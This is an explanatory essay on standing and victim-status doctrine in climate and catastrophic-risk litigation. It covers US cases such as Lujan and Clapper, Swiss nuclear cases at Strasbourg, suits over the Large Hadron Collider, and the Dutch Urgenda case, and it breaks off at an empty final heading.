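# Rights-based climate litigation and the demand for identifiable present victims

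## What courts ask of a claimant before they hear a case

In rights-based climate litigation, claimants argue that a state's or company's conduct on climate change violates human or constitutional rights. The best-known line of cases began in 2013, when Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for cutting its emissions too slowly. People have since brought similar suits in many other countries, usually asking a court to order their government to do more. Claimants must show that they are entitled to bring a case before a judge considers their arguments about the climate or their rights, and many suits have ended because they could not.

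Courts have not consistently insisted on identifiable people whom climate change was already harming, though the results are often summarized that way. Urgenda won without putting forward any individual victim. In *Juliana v. United States*, the appeal judges accepted that the young claimants had been injured but dismissed the suit because they thought a court could not supply the remedy. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights turned away the individual women and found in favour of their association. Since 2025 the same question of who may sue has come up in lawsuits against developers of artificial intelligence, some of them about a catastrophe that has not happened.

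Standing is the right to bring a particular case. Suppose a factory leaks solvent into the ground and the chemical turns up in a neighbour's well. She can produce a laboratory report, identify the factory as the source, and ask for an order to stop the leak and pay for clean water. A man three hundred kilometres away reads about the leak and also sues, because he objects to pollution. He may well be right that the factory is breaking the law, but in most legal systems the judge will dismiss his case because nothing has happened to him. Scalia (1983), in *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers*, reduced the requirement to a question: "What's it to you?" He was then a federal appeals judge and later joined the US Supreme Court, whose justices have continued to quote the line.

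### The American test

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies" but defines neither word. Under the modern reading, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a claimant must establish three things.

1. Injury in fact. She has suffered a harm, or is about to. The harm must be concrete, meaning real rather than abstract. It must be particularized, meaning that it affects her personally. And it must be actual or imminent, which excludes conjecture.
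2. Causation. The harm is fairly traceable to what the defendant did, and does not come from the independent choices of somebody outside the case.
3. Redressability. A ruling in her favour would probably remedy the harm, through an order that the court has power to make.

The facts of *Lujan* show how much can depend on whether an injury is "imminent". The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the interior secretary about projects that might threaten a protected species. In 1986 the government limited that duty to projects in the United States or on the high seas, and conservation groups sued. Two of their members gave evidence of personal harm. Joyce Kelly had gone to Egypt to see the habitat of the Nile crocodile and meant to go again. Amy Skilbred had visited a site in Sri Lanka where a development project with American funding threatened elephants and leopards. When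 a lawyer asked when she would return, she said that there was a civil war and she did not know, but it would not be next year. The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury, though definite travel plans might have.

Scalia also found a problem with the remedy, though only three other justices joined him on it. The agencies that paid for foreign projects were not defendants, so an order against the interior secretary might not bind them. The American aid agency had supplied less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project, which might go ahead and do as much harm without that money. A government responsible for a small share of the world's emissions could use the same argument.

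*Lujan* also makes standing depend on whom the government regulates. A person regulated directly can nearly always challenge the rule. Standing is much harder to establish when the complaint is that the government has failed to regulate somebody else, because the harm then depends on how third parties behave. Most climate claims against governments are at least partly of this second kind, since the claimants want the state to restrain power stations, farms and drivers.

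The strictest wording on how likely a future injury must be comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke to people abroad whom they expected the government to monitor. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The claimants' fear depended on five guesses all being right: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law and not another, that the special surveillance court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that it would pick up the claimants' own conversations. The Court also held that they could not rely on the money they had spent to avoid being overheard, because then anyone could gain standing by spending money to avoid a feared injury.

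In a footnote to the same opinion, the majority acknowledged that earlier cases had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but did not settle whether that was really a different standard. Sand, in *Standing Uncertainty*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argued for reading the phrase in terms of expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million would then weigh the same as the certain loss of $10,000. A small chance of an enormous harm, which plainly fails the "certainly impending" test, could therefore be enough. The justices have kept to probability and timing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court required an injury that has already occurred or is "likely to occur soon".

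### Victims under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 34 of the Convention, a person, group or non-governmental organisation may apply only if it can claim to be the victim of a violation. This victim status is the court's version of standing for individuals. It rules out an actio popularis, a suit that anyone may bring in the public interest without a personal stake.

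Climate applicants mostly invoke two rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 protects life, and requires states to take steps to safeguard it as well as refrain from killing. Article 8 protects a person's private and family life and home. *Climate change* (2026), a joint factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, confirms that the Convention contains no explicit right to a healthy environment. Applicants can still complain of pollution under Article 8, which the Court has long applied where environmental damage affects someone's health, well-being or quality of life. The decline of a forest or a river is not enough unless it affects a person.

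Before it turned to climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights set out its existing law on who counts as a victim:

- Direct victims are people whom the act or omission has personally affected. The state need not have singled them out.
- Indirect victims are people whom a violation against someone else also harms, typically the close relatives of a person who has died.
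- Potential victims are people whom a violation may affect although nobody has yet applied the measure to them individually.

That last category covers two situations. In the first, a law already forces the applicant to change his behaviour or risk prosecution, and the Court accepts such applicants fairly readily. In the second, the applicant says he will be harmed later, but the Court in principle examines violations only after they have occurred and makes exceptions only in "highly exceptional circumstances". He must produce convincing evidence that a violation is likely to occur and to affect him personally.

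In environmental cases, this requirement is less strict than it sounds and closer to the American rule, which allows people to sue over an imminent injury. A serious enough risk can itself interfere with Article 8 rights, so someone who lives beside a dangerous plant can complain before anything has exploded. The judges consider how severe the harm or risk is, how long it lasts and how closely it is linked to the applicant, often by asking how near she lives.

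Associations are in a weaker position because an organisation cannot complain that smoke has damaged its own health. The Strasbourg Court has, however, let organisations apply for individuals who could not do so themselves, as when a Romanian legal charity brought a case for Valentin Câmpeanu, who had died in a psychiatric hospital. In such cases the association has representative standing, which means it speaks for people whose rights are at stake without being a victim itself. National law can be far more generous. Dutch law, for example, let Urgenda sue in the interest of the country's residents. In 2024 the Strasbourg Court set a separate test for climate cases.

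### Four questions that often run together

A judge who says that a claimant lacks a personal stake may have any of four difficulties in mind:

- Timing: is the harm present or future?
- Identity: can anyone say who the harmed person is?
- Distinctness: is the harm different from everyone else's?
- Remedy: can a court do anything about it?

The neighbour with the poisoned well meets all of these requirements, so the ordinary case gives no reason to separate them. Other cases show that present harm and an identifiable victim are separate requirements. A family whose house stands in the path of a planned motorway has not yet been harmed, but is already identifiable. Conversely, if a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 a year to 110, about ten people a year are suffering a present harm, but doctors may be unable to say which ten.

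The requirement that a claimant's injury be distinct from other people's causes the most confusion. In 1973 the US Supreme Court allowed a group of law students to challenge an increase in railway freight charges. They argued that the increase would make recycled goods more expensive, so people would recycle less and more litter would end up in the parks the students used. They also said the air they breathed had become dirtier. The Court accepted all this and hinted that everyone who breathed the country's air could have sued. Scalia thought the decision a low point. Yet each of those people is identifiable, and on the students' account the harm had already begun. The only objection to them as claimants is that so many others share the injury.

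An injury can be personal even when many people suffer it, as when a thousand neighbours each have a poisoned well. But American courts will not hear a suit from citizens who share only a wish that the government obey the law. The U.S. Supreme Court can still be generous about what sets a claimant apart. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), it allowed a congressman who had won his previous election with 75% of the vote to challenge the counting of late postal ballots. He did not have to show any real risk of losing, because a candidate's interest in a lawful count differs in kind from a voter's.

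A claim can fail on remedy even when the judges accept the injury, as happened in *Juliana*. Whether a remedy is available also depends on what the claimant asks for. A man whom a factory poisoned ten years ago may sue for compensation, but if the factory has closed, his past injury will not get him an injunction because there is nothing left to stop.

A present victim is a named living person who has already suffered harm or is about to. Such a person meets the requirements of timing and identity but may still lose on distinctness or remedy.

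### The case for standing rules, and the case against

Scalia based his defence of standing on the separation of powers. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority. When the government neglects a duty it owes to everybody, the majority can protect itself at the next election, and a claimant is not harmed more than other people just by caring more. He added that judges come from a highly educated class and are shielded from voters, which makes them well suited to defending individuals against the majority but badly placed to decide what is good for the public.

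Others defend the rules as a way of getting better decisions. A claimant with something to lose brings the judge a real dispute, with facts that both sides can test, which the U.S. Supreme Court has contrasted with the atmosphere of a debating society. The Court also noted that standing rules leave the decision to sue to the people most affected. Scalia himself was unconvinced by the argument about sharper disputes. He pointed out that organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union are often the best adversaries available, yet the doctrine excludes them unless they can find an injured person to join.

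Courts also have limited capacity. If being affected by climate change were enough to bring a case, a huge part of Europe's population could apply to Strasbourg, a difficulty the European Court of Human Rights raised in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

The standard objection is that these rules work worst for the most widespread harms, because if an injury has to set the claimant apart, a wrong that affects everyone may have no claimant. Scalia accepted this, recognising that excluding everyone who could raise an issue excludes the issue itself. The U.S. Supreme Court took the same position in *Clapper*, where it said that the absence of any other possible claimant is not a reason to grant standing. Re's February 2026 column, *Standing in and after Bost*, argues instead that judges should ask whether a better claimant exists, and that the lack of one often counts in favour of the person before them.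 Re observes that the *Clapper* majority, despite its disclaimers, took care to name other people who might be able to sue.

Sunstein (2022), in *Injury In Fact, Transformed*, traces the injury requirement to a 1970 Supreme Court opinion by Justice William O. Douglas, who wanted to let more people into court. Sunstein finds no basis for the requirement in the text or history of the Constitution. If he is right, judges chose much of its strictness and could revise it.

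Scalia's argument has a weak point when applied to climate change, because it assumes that the people who suffer from a government's neglect can vote it out. Much of the damage from a country's emissions will fall on foreigners, children and people not yet born, none of whom vote there. They look rather like the minorities he wanted courts to protect. But the unborn cannot be named, and much of the harm to the others lies years ahead, so the requirements on timing and identity are obstacles even if courts accept the rest of their case.

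## Suits over disasters that had not happened, 1978 to 2010

Long before the climate cases, people were suing over disasters that had not happened. Most of the early suits concerned nuclear power. People living near the plants feared an accident that engineers thought very unlikely but could not rule out. Some claimants got a hearing, usually because they could point to something smaller that was already affecting them or soon would.

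### Warm lakes and a meltdown

In the 1950s American companies told Congress that they would stay out of nuclear power if a single accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total liability for one accident at $560 million. Duke Power, a utility, later began building two nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. In 1973 forty people who lived nearby, an environmental group and a labour organisation sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. They argued that a severe accident would destroy far more than $560 million worth of property and that the law took away their right to recover the rest.

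No such accident had ever happened, so the cap had not yet cost them anything. The U.S. Supreme Court still let them sue, on indirect grounds, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The trial judge had found that the plants would heat two lakes that people used for recreation and would release small amounts of radiation. He had also found that Duke probably could not finish or run the plants without the cap, because suppliers would pull out. One of Duke's executives had testified that several firms told him so. On these findings, the cap made the plants possible and a ruling against it would probably spare the lakes, which satisfied the requirements of injury, causation and remedy. The Court left open whether the risk of a meltdown, or the neighbours' present fear of one, would have been enough alone.

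Justice Potter Stewart could not see why an interest in the local water temperature should entitle anyone to challenge a compensation scheme for an unrelated accident. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the case depended on a "string of contingencies", and thought that the majority was giving the country legal advice. The majority answered that the Court had required a link between the injury and the constitutional claim only in suits by taxpayers. That may be a correct reading of the precedents, but the result is odd because the neighbours were not asking the judges to rule on the lakes.

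The U.S. Supreme Court also saw no reason to wait for an accident. It reasoned that an accident would settle some scientific questions but would not help judges decide whether Congress could limit liability. The Court let the neighbours sue but ruled against them. It found the cap reasonable, partly because Congress had promised to take further action after a disaster and partly because damage above the cap was so improbable. A footnote cited a 1975 government study, which estimated that each year a reactor ran carried a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident causing nearly $100 million in property damage. The chance of an accident causing 3,300 early deaths and about $14 billion in damage, 25 times the cap, was 1 in a billion.

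### Proving danger in order to get a hearing

Europe's leading nuclear cases came from Switzerland, where the government licensed power stations and nobody could appeal against its decision to a court. In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg plant near Bern asked to run it indefinitely and to produce 10% more power. More than 28,000 objections arrived, three quarters of them from Germany and Austria. The government rejected them all and extended the licence to 2002. Ten residents of villages four or five kilometres from the plant then brought the complaint that the European Court of Human Rights decided in *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997).

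Lawyers often cite the case as authority that a feared disaster must be imminent, but the judges unanimously accepted the residents as victims, because the Swiss government had itself treated their objections as admissible. The residents lost for another reason. They relied on Article 6 of the Convention, which entitles people to a fair hearing before a tribunal when a decision determines their civil rights. They wanted a Swiss court to review the plant's safety, and did not ask the Court to find that the plant violated their right to life.

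Article 6 applies only if the outcome of the proceedings is directly decisive for the right in question. The European Court of Human Rights held, by twelve votes to eight, that the licensing decision was too loosely connected to the residents' physical safety. The majority found that the residents had not proved that they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. Without such a danger, the Court said, the effects of any safety measures the government might have ordered were hypothetical.

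Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti, writing for seven of the dissenters, asked whether people had to suffer radiation before they could go to court. He noted that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to households in the inner zone, while everyone further away would get them only after an incident. That was fairly good evidence that officials thought these residents were at particular risk. The ruling was also somewhat circular, since the residents wanted a tribunal to examine how dangerous the plant was, and the Court refused them one because they had not already proved the danger.

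Neighbours of another Swiss reactor, Beznau II, tried to meet the test with better evidence. They submitted a report by a German research institute that listed defects in the cooling, fire protection and emergency power systems. They also asked the judges to distinguish between a right to have a court review the licence, for which a serious risk should be enough, and a right to have the plant closed. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), a majority of twelve to five applied the earlier test unchanged. Official inspectors and international missions had rated the plant well, and the majority did not think the German report showed an imminent danger to these particular people.

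The applicants weakened their case by arguing that every nuclear plant endangered human health. The majority took this as a challenge to nuclear power itself, which it thought each country should decide on through its democratic processes. Swiss voters had rejected a nuclear phase-out in 1990. The five dissenters replied that even after a vote in favour of nuclear power, a court could usefully check whether a particular plant complied with the law. They also thought imminent danger "virtually impossible to prove" for such an installation, since past catastrophes had come without warning. If they were right, the imminence test excludes the sudden accidents that people living near a reactor fear most.

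### Waste, weapons tests and disputed science

The UN Human Rights Committee is an expert body that hears individual complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. It accepted a nuclear claimant more readily when the radiation was already around her. *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982, reprinted in *International Environmental Law Reports*) came from Port Hope, Ontario, a town of 10,000 people. A state-owned refinery had dumped radioactive waste there between 1945 and 1952, and residents had unknowingly built houses with some of it. When a local campaigner complained in 1980, about 200,000 tons remained, some of it roughly 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

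She brought the complaint for herself, for 129 residents who had authorised her to act, and for future generations. The Committee accepted her standing for herself and the residents, so it saw no need to decide whether anyone could complain for people not yet born. It treated her mention of them as an expression of concern. The complaint failed because she had not first tried the Canadian courts. She had argued that suing would be futile because a court would want proof of injury, and the harm from low-level radiation takes many years to appear. The Committee was not persuaded and listed several legal actions she could have brought.

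France's last nuclear tests, which President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995, led to a harder case. Three residents of Tahiti complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about the tests, which were to take place beneath two atolls in the South Pacific. One of them soon moved his complaint to Strasbourg. France had carried out six explosions by the time the Committee decided the other two residents' case, *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996). The two said that leaking radiation would reach them through the sea and the fish they ate. Their lawyer conceded that it was too early to measure the damage, because cancers can take 10 to 30 years to develop.

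The UN Human Rights Committee required them to show that the tests had already affected their rights or posed "a real threat" of doing so, and decided that they had shown neither. They also argued that the explosions were cracking the atolls and raising the chance of a catastrophic accident. The Committee noted that scientists disagreed sharply about this and said it could not determine who was right. It declared the complaint inadmissible but repeated its earlier statement that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life. The parallel complaint had already failed in Strasbourg. European Voice (1995) reported that the European Commission of Human Rights wanted more than "mere suspicion or conjecture" and also declined to judge the competing scientific reports.

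Neither body found that the tests were safe. Both left the scientific dispute unresolved, so under their rules the claimants lost. To win under such rules, a government only has to sustain a credible scientific disagreement, and the French government also controlled access to the test sites.

In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the connection between the policy and any particular person was weaker still. The complainants objected to the Dutch government's position that using nuclear weapons could be lawful. The UN Human Rights Committee held that this position did not subject each of them to an existing or imminent violation of the right to life, and again found no victims. The number of complainants made no difference, because they were all in the same position as the rest of the population.

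### The collider that might destroy the Earth

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons in the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. Before it started up in September 2008, a few critics warned that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would consume the planet, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. CERN's physicists answered that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

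In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in a federal court in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider. They wanted the United States to stop taking part in the project until it had assessed the danger under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* that September without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. She found that there was no major federal action to assess, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project.

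The appeal court reached the same result in 2010 on standing. It held that Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear is not an injury. It added that even if such a fear were an injury, the United States had only observer status on CERN's council, so the destruction of the Earth would not be traceable to the lack of an American study, and an American court order would not prevent it. Wagner would have lost on this second ground even with excellent evidence of danger. The court's reasoning here closely resembles the argument about small American contributions to foreign projects that four justices had accepted in *Lujan*.

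A German woman living in Zurich had a better defendant in the German state, which is a member of CERN and votes on its council. She argued that the state had a constitutional duty to protect her life by acting against the experiments. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint. The court required her to explain coherently how the experiments could cause a disaster, though not to prove that one was likely. A general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from giving an explanation. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a sufficiently dire warning about it.

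Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thought courts should be able to do better than this. His article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) imagines a judge who must decide whether to halt the collider and cannot avoid the question on procedural grounds. The usual method of weighing harms fails here. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing the 6.8 billion people then alive amounts to 136 expected deaths, and if the judge also counts everyone who would otherwise have been born later, the figure has no obvious upper limit, so multiplication would justify stopping nearly anything. Sand's student note, which proposed reading "substantial risk" as probability times size, has the same problem, because almost any story about human extinction would meet that test.

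Johnson was not satisfied with deferring to the experts either, because most people who understood the physics well enough to judge it belonged to the profession that wanted to run the experiment, and a judge could hardly check their equations. He proposed that the judge assess how far to trust the reassurance by asking how well established the underlying theory was, whether the safety argument had changed over time, and whether the people who made it stood to gain or faced pressure to agree with their colleagues. CERN's argument had changed. Physicists at first thought that the collider could not make black holes. When new theories suggested that it might, they argued that the holes would evaporate, and they later added evidence from the survival of very dense stars.

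An invented example shows the value of these questions. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious mistake, and the real chance in those cases is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error alone then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure. A judge who cannot improve on the physicists' estimate may still be able to help assess how likely a mistake is.

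The last of those three numbers is the weak point, because nobody knows how dangerous the collider would be if the safety argument were wrong, and any estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions. Johnson's method also applies only after a judge has agreed to hear the case, so it would not have helped Wagner, whose defendant did not run the collider.

### Counting victims nobody can name

Some risks are small for each person but fall on so many people that a few are nearly certain to suffer. A 2006 case before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, shows how much the result can depend on how judges count such risks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that let farmers and others keep using methyl bromide. This pesticide damages the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet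 light. NRDC argued that the rule allowed more than an international agreement permitted.

The judges first dismissed the case in March. They worked out that the rule gave each person a 1 in 4.2 billion chance of dying in any one year, and thought that trivial. The group asked for a rehearing, and in August the same judges withdrew their opinion and found that it had standing after all. Now they looked at non-fatal skin cancer over a lifetime. They put that risk at about 1 in 200,000 per person, and the group had nearly half a million members. With 490,000 members the sum is

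490,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.45 expected cases.

The court accepted a range of two to four cancer cases among the group's members, though four cases would need a risk nearer 1 in 120,000. If each member independently faces the 1 in 200,000 risk, the chance that at least one of them will get cancer because of the rule is about 91%. The group later lost because the court held that the international decisions the group relied on were not law that American judges could enforce.

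Nobody could predict which members would fall ill, or identify them afterwards, because a skin cancer does not show what caused it. The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a dispute over timber sales in national forests. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the Sierra Club, with more than 700,000 members, must have some who would visit the affected land. Scalia, writing for a majority of five, replied that a statistical probability was not enough and that the organisation had to identify at least one member who would suffer harm. He allowed an exception where the conduct affects all of an organisation's members.

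Whether the ozone case survives *Summers* depends on what counts as the injury. If the injury is the cancer, the group cannot name anyone who will get it. If it is the added risk, the group can name any member, since all of them already bear it, but a judge may dismiss a risk of 1 in 200,000 as negligible.

### The unborn, and a coastline

The Supreme Court of the Philippines went much further than any American court in *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* (1993). A group of children, acting through their parents, sued on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. They asked the courts to cancel the country's timber licences, alleging that loggers were clearing so much rainforest that almost none would be left by the time the children were adults. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it. The justices had "no difficulty" in letting the children represent later generations,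 reasoning that each generation owes the next a healthy environment. They also held that people could enforce the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" in court, although the Constitution lists it among state policies rather than in the bill of rights.

Environmental lawyers around the world have cited the decision ever since. Dante Gatmaytan, a Philippine legal scholar, called it a pyrrhic victory in *The Illusion of Intergenerational Equity* (2003). The children were alive and had their own interest in the forests, so they could have sued without mentioning anyone else, and the court did not need the famous passage about the unborn to reach its result. The Supreme Court also did not cancel any licences. It sent the case back for trial, where the claimants did not pursue it. His criticism seems right about what the court had to decide, but it does not undermine the ruling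 on the constitutional right, which the children did need.

In the United States, the main opening for such suits came through a state government. Massachusetts, together with other states, cities and environmental groups, challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in their favour in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens, who had found the chain of reasoning in *Duke Power* too delicate, wrote the opinion. Rising seas had already begun to cover some of the state's extensive coastal land and would cover more by 2100. Stevens held that Massachusetts had suffered an injury as a landowner, and that it did not matter how many others shared the risk. He also said states deserved "special solicitude" because they had given up powers to the federal government when they joined the union.

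The agency argued that American cars were too small a part of the problem for a court order to make a difference. Stevens answered that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide and that regulators usually deal with large problems in steps. It was enough that an order would slow global warming, even if it did not stop it. He also wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". Wagner received far less generous treatment three years later, but Stevens could also point to shoreline that was already under water.

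Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. He doubted that the state had shown any loss of land traceable to the lack of car emissions rules, and noted that the possible error in its elevation model was as large as the predicted rise in sea level. He also thought the majority had invented "special solicitude" because Massachusetts could not meet the ordinary test for standing. If he was right, the decision offered less to individuals and associations, who have no sovereign territory to lose.

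## Urgenda: a foundation sues for all residents of the Netherlands, 2013 to 2019

Urgenda, short for "urgent agenda", is a foundation whose by-laws commit it to a more sustainable society, "beginning in the Netherlands". It had no land or health of its own to lose, but it sued the Dutch state in its own right and for 886 people who had authorised it to do so. Its summons, which Urgenda (2014) later published in English, reached the District Court in The Hague on 20 November 2013.

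The two sides agreed on most of the facts. The government accepted that warming of more than 2°C would be dangerous and that emissions in 2050 had to be 80 to 95% lower than in 1990. They disagreed about how much to cut by 2020. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had described a scenario with a better than even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In that scenario, developed countries would emit 25 to 40% less in 2020 than in 1990. The Netherlands had planned a 30% cut, but after 2011 it replaced this with the European Union's joint target of 20%. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) later noted that the government had never given a scientific reason for the change. Urgenda sought an order to cut emissions by 40%, or at least 25%, by the end of 2020.

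### How a foundation can sue for everyone

A claimant in a Dutch civil court normally needs a sufficient interest of her own. Since 1994, Article 3:305a of the Civil Code has also let associations and foundations sue to protect the "similar interests" of other people. When Urgenda went to court, the rule worked like this:

1. The organisation's by-laws had to cover the interests it wanted to defend.
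2. Those interests had to be similar enough for a judge to bundle them and answer the common questions once.
3. The organisation had to have tried to reach an agreement with the defendant. Urgenda had approached the government, which sent a sympathetic but vague reply in December 2012.

Suppose a water company's old pipes are putting lead into the water of 50,000 homes. An organisation could ask a judge to order the company to replace them. The order would be the same for every household, so the judge would not need to know how much lead any one family had drunk. That would matter only if the families wanted compensation.

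The government accepted that Urgenda could sue for Dutch people now alive, but objected that some of them might not want the foundation to represent them. The Hague Court of Appeal answered by quoting the parliamentary papers on Article 3:305a. Legislators had expected suits on behalf of "an indeterminable, very large group" and did not mind if some people in that group disagreed with the suit's aim.

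The government raised a more basic objection in the country's highest court. It argued that the rights to life and to a home belong to individuals, so nobody could combine them into a claim for society as a whole. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) held that the residents' interests were similar enough to combine, and that doing so protected them efficiently. This answer is easier to accept for climate change than for many other harms, because a country has only one total of emissions and a judge could not order a level that protected one resident but not her neighbour.

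### From negligence to human rights

The District Court ruled for Urgenda on 24 June 2015 under the Dutch law of negligence rather than human rights law. It held that Urgenda, as an organisation, could not be a victim under Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and so could not invoke Articles 2 and 8 directly. Under Dutch negligence law, it is unlawful to take less care than society may expect. The leading case, from 1965, concerned an open cellar hatch. Courts consider how likely an accident was, how bad it could be and how much trouble it would have been to prevent.

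The judges asked similar questions about the climate. They found that the danger was grave and very likely to materialise without further measures, and that the government had known about it since 1992. They also found that the precautions were not too onerous, since the government had not argued that a larger cut was unaffordable and had told the court that a 30% cut was still possible if the European Union adopted that target soon. They therefore held that a cut of less than 25% was negligent. The court ordered only 25% because it thought a higher figure would intrude on the government's discretion. It used Articles 2 and 8 only as a guide to how much care the government owed.

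The court rejected the claims of the 886 individuals. It did not decide whether they had standing, because Urgenda had already won everything they could gain.

The Hague Court of Appeal upheld the order on 9 October 2018 but based it on treaty rights instead of negligence. It held that Article 34 governs only who may apply to the Strasbourg court, while Dutch law governs who may sue in the Netherlands. Residents can invoke Articles 2 and 8 before a Dutch judge because these rights have direct effect in Dutch law, and Article 3:305a let Urgenda do so on their behalf. The court found that the government had breached its positive obligation, the duty to act to protect these rights.

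The new basis helped Urgenda because treaty rights take precedence over Dutch statutes, which made it harder for the government to argue that the whole matter belonged to parliament. It also had a disadvantage, because Dutch courts have to read the Convention as the Strasbourg judges do, and those judges had not yet decided a climate case.

### The unborn and people abroad

The District Court read Urgenda's by-laws generously. It took their goal of a "sustainable society" to concern people in other countries and later generations too, so it let the foundation argue for all of them. To justify the order, the court only had to find that the government had wronged the present or future population of the Netherlands, and it left open whether a claim for foreigners could have succeeded.

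On appeal, the government argued that Urgenda could represent neither foreigners nor Dutch people not yet born. The Hague Court of Appeal declined to decide the question because it would not affect the result. Urgenda could sue for living Dutch people anyway, and the younger ones in particular would face the effects of climate change in their own lifetimes. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the claim concerned only current residents.

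The court could rely on living residents because the evidence placed the harm within their lifetimes. Greenhouse gases take 30 to 40 years to have their full warming effect, and the government had not contested Urgenda's statement that an inadequate climate policy would lead to hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe in the second half of the century. A child who was ten at the time of the appeal judgment will be 42 in 2050. The UN Human Rights Committee had likewise relied on living residents in the Port Hope case. Judges could not use this reasoning for a danger that would arrive only after everyone now alive had died.

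### An immediate risk several decades away

Under the Strasbourg case law, a state must act when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives. The government argued that the threat from climate change was too general and too global to count. On 20 December 2019, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands interpreted "immediate" to mean that a danger threatens people directly, not that it will arrive soon, so a risk can qualify even if it may take decades to materialise. The people in danger also do not have to be particular individuals. Where an environmental hazard threatens a whole region, Articles 2 and 8 protect everyone who lives there. In this case the region was the entire country, part of which could become uninhabitable if the sea rose sharply.

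The court cited Strasbourg cases for both parts of this reading. One was a Turkish case about Article 8, in which the pollution might not have appeared for twenty to fifty years. In another, gas exploded at a rubbish tip after the authorities had known of the danger for years. For the point about whole populations, the court cited cases about pollution across entire areas.

These precedents support the reading less firmly than the court suggested. An explosion that could happen on any day is imminent in the ordinary sense, even if the danger has existed for a long time, and the two Turkish cases concerned particular places and the people near them. The Dutch judges nevertheless thought the answer was clear enough that they didn't need to ask the Strasbourg court for an advisory opinion, which had been possible since June 2019. Both parties also wanted a ruling before the end of the year,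 because the deadline for the emissions cut was only a year away. In 2024 the Strasbourg judges were much stricter about which individuals count as victims of climate change.

The Dutch courts also treated scientific uncertainty differently from the UN committee that heard the complaint about French nuclear tests, where the claimants lost because scientists disagreed. The Dutch judges applied the precautionary principle, under which a government may not postpone protective measures just because the science is not fully certain. The Hague Court of Appeal pointed out that the climate might reach tipping points and change abruptly, so the outcome could be worse than expected as well as better. But the government had accepted the main findings of climate science, so the judges never had to decide which experts were right about whether the danger was real. *Urgenda* is therefore a stronger precedent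 for dangers that are distant than for dangers that scientists dispute.

### A drop in the ocean

The Netherlands produced about 0.5% of the world's emissions. The government calculated that the additional cut Urgenda wanted would amount to 0.04% to 0.09% of the global total. Urgenda conceded that this was a drop in the ocean. The government concluded that the foundation had no real interest in getting the order.

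The Supreme Court of the Netherlands answered with the principle of partial responsibility, under which each country is responsible for its share of a harm that many countries cause together. It relied on the UN climate convention, which expects every country to act according to its responsibilities and means, and on the rule that states must not cause each other harm. International lawyers reason the same way when several states pollute one river. The court added that if a small share were a defence, a country could easily escape responsibility by pointing to other countries' shares.

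The court also argued from the carbon budget, which is the amount of greenhouse gas that the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature limit. Every tonne that a country avoids emitting leaves more of the budget, so "no reduction is negligible". The court cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which Justice Stevens had made much the same point about emissions from American cars.

This shows that a Dutch cut would do some good, but not that it would spare any particular resident a flood or a heatwave. The government maintained that the cut would have no measurable effect on the temperature. An American court might have dismissed the case for lack of redressability. The Hague Court of Appeal had explained that Dutch judges did not have to, because Urgenda wanted an order rather than damages. A real risk was therefore enough, and causation played only a limited part.

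### Who decides how much is enough

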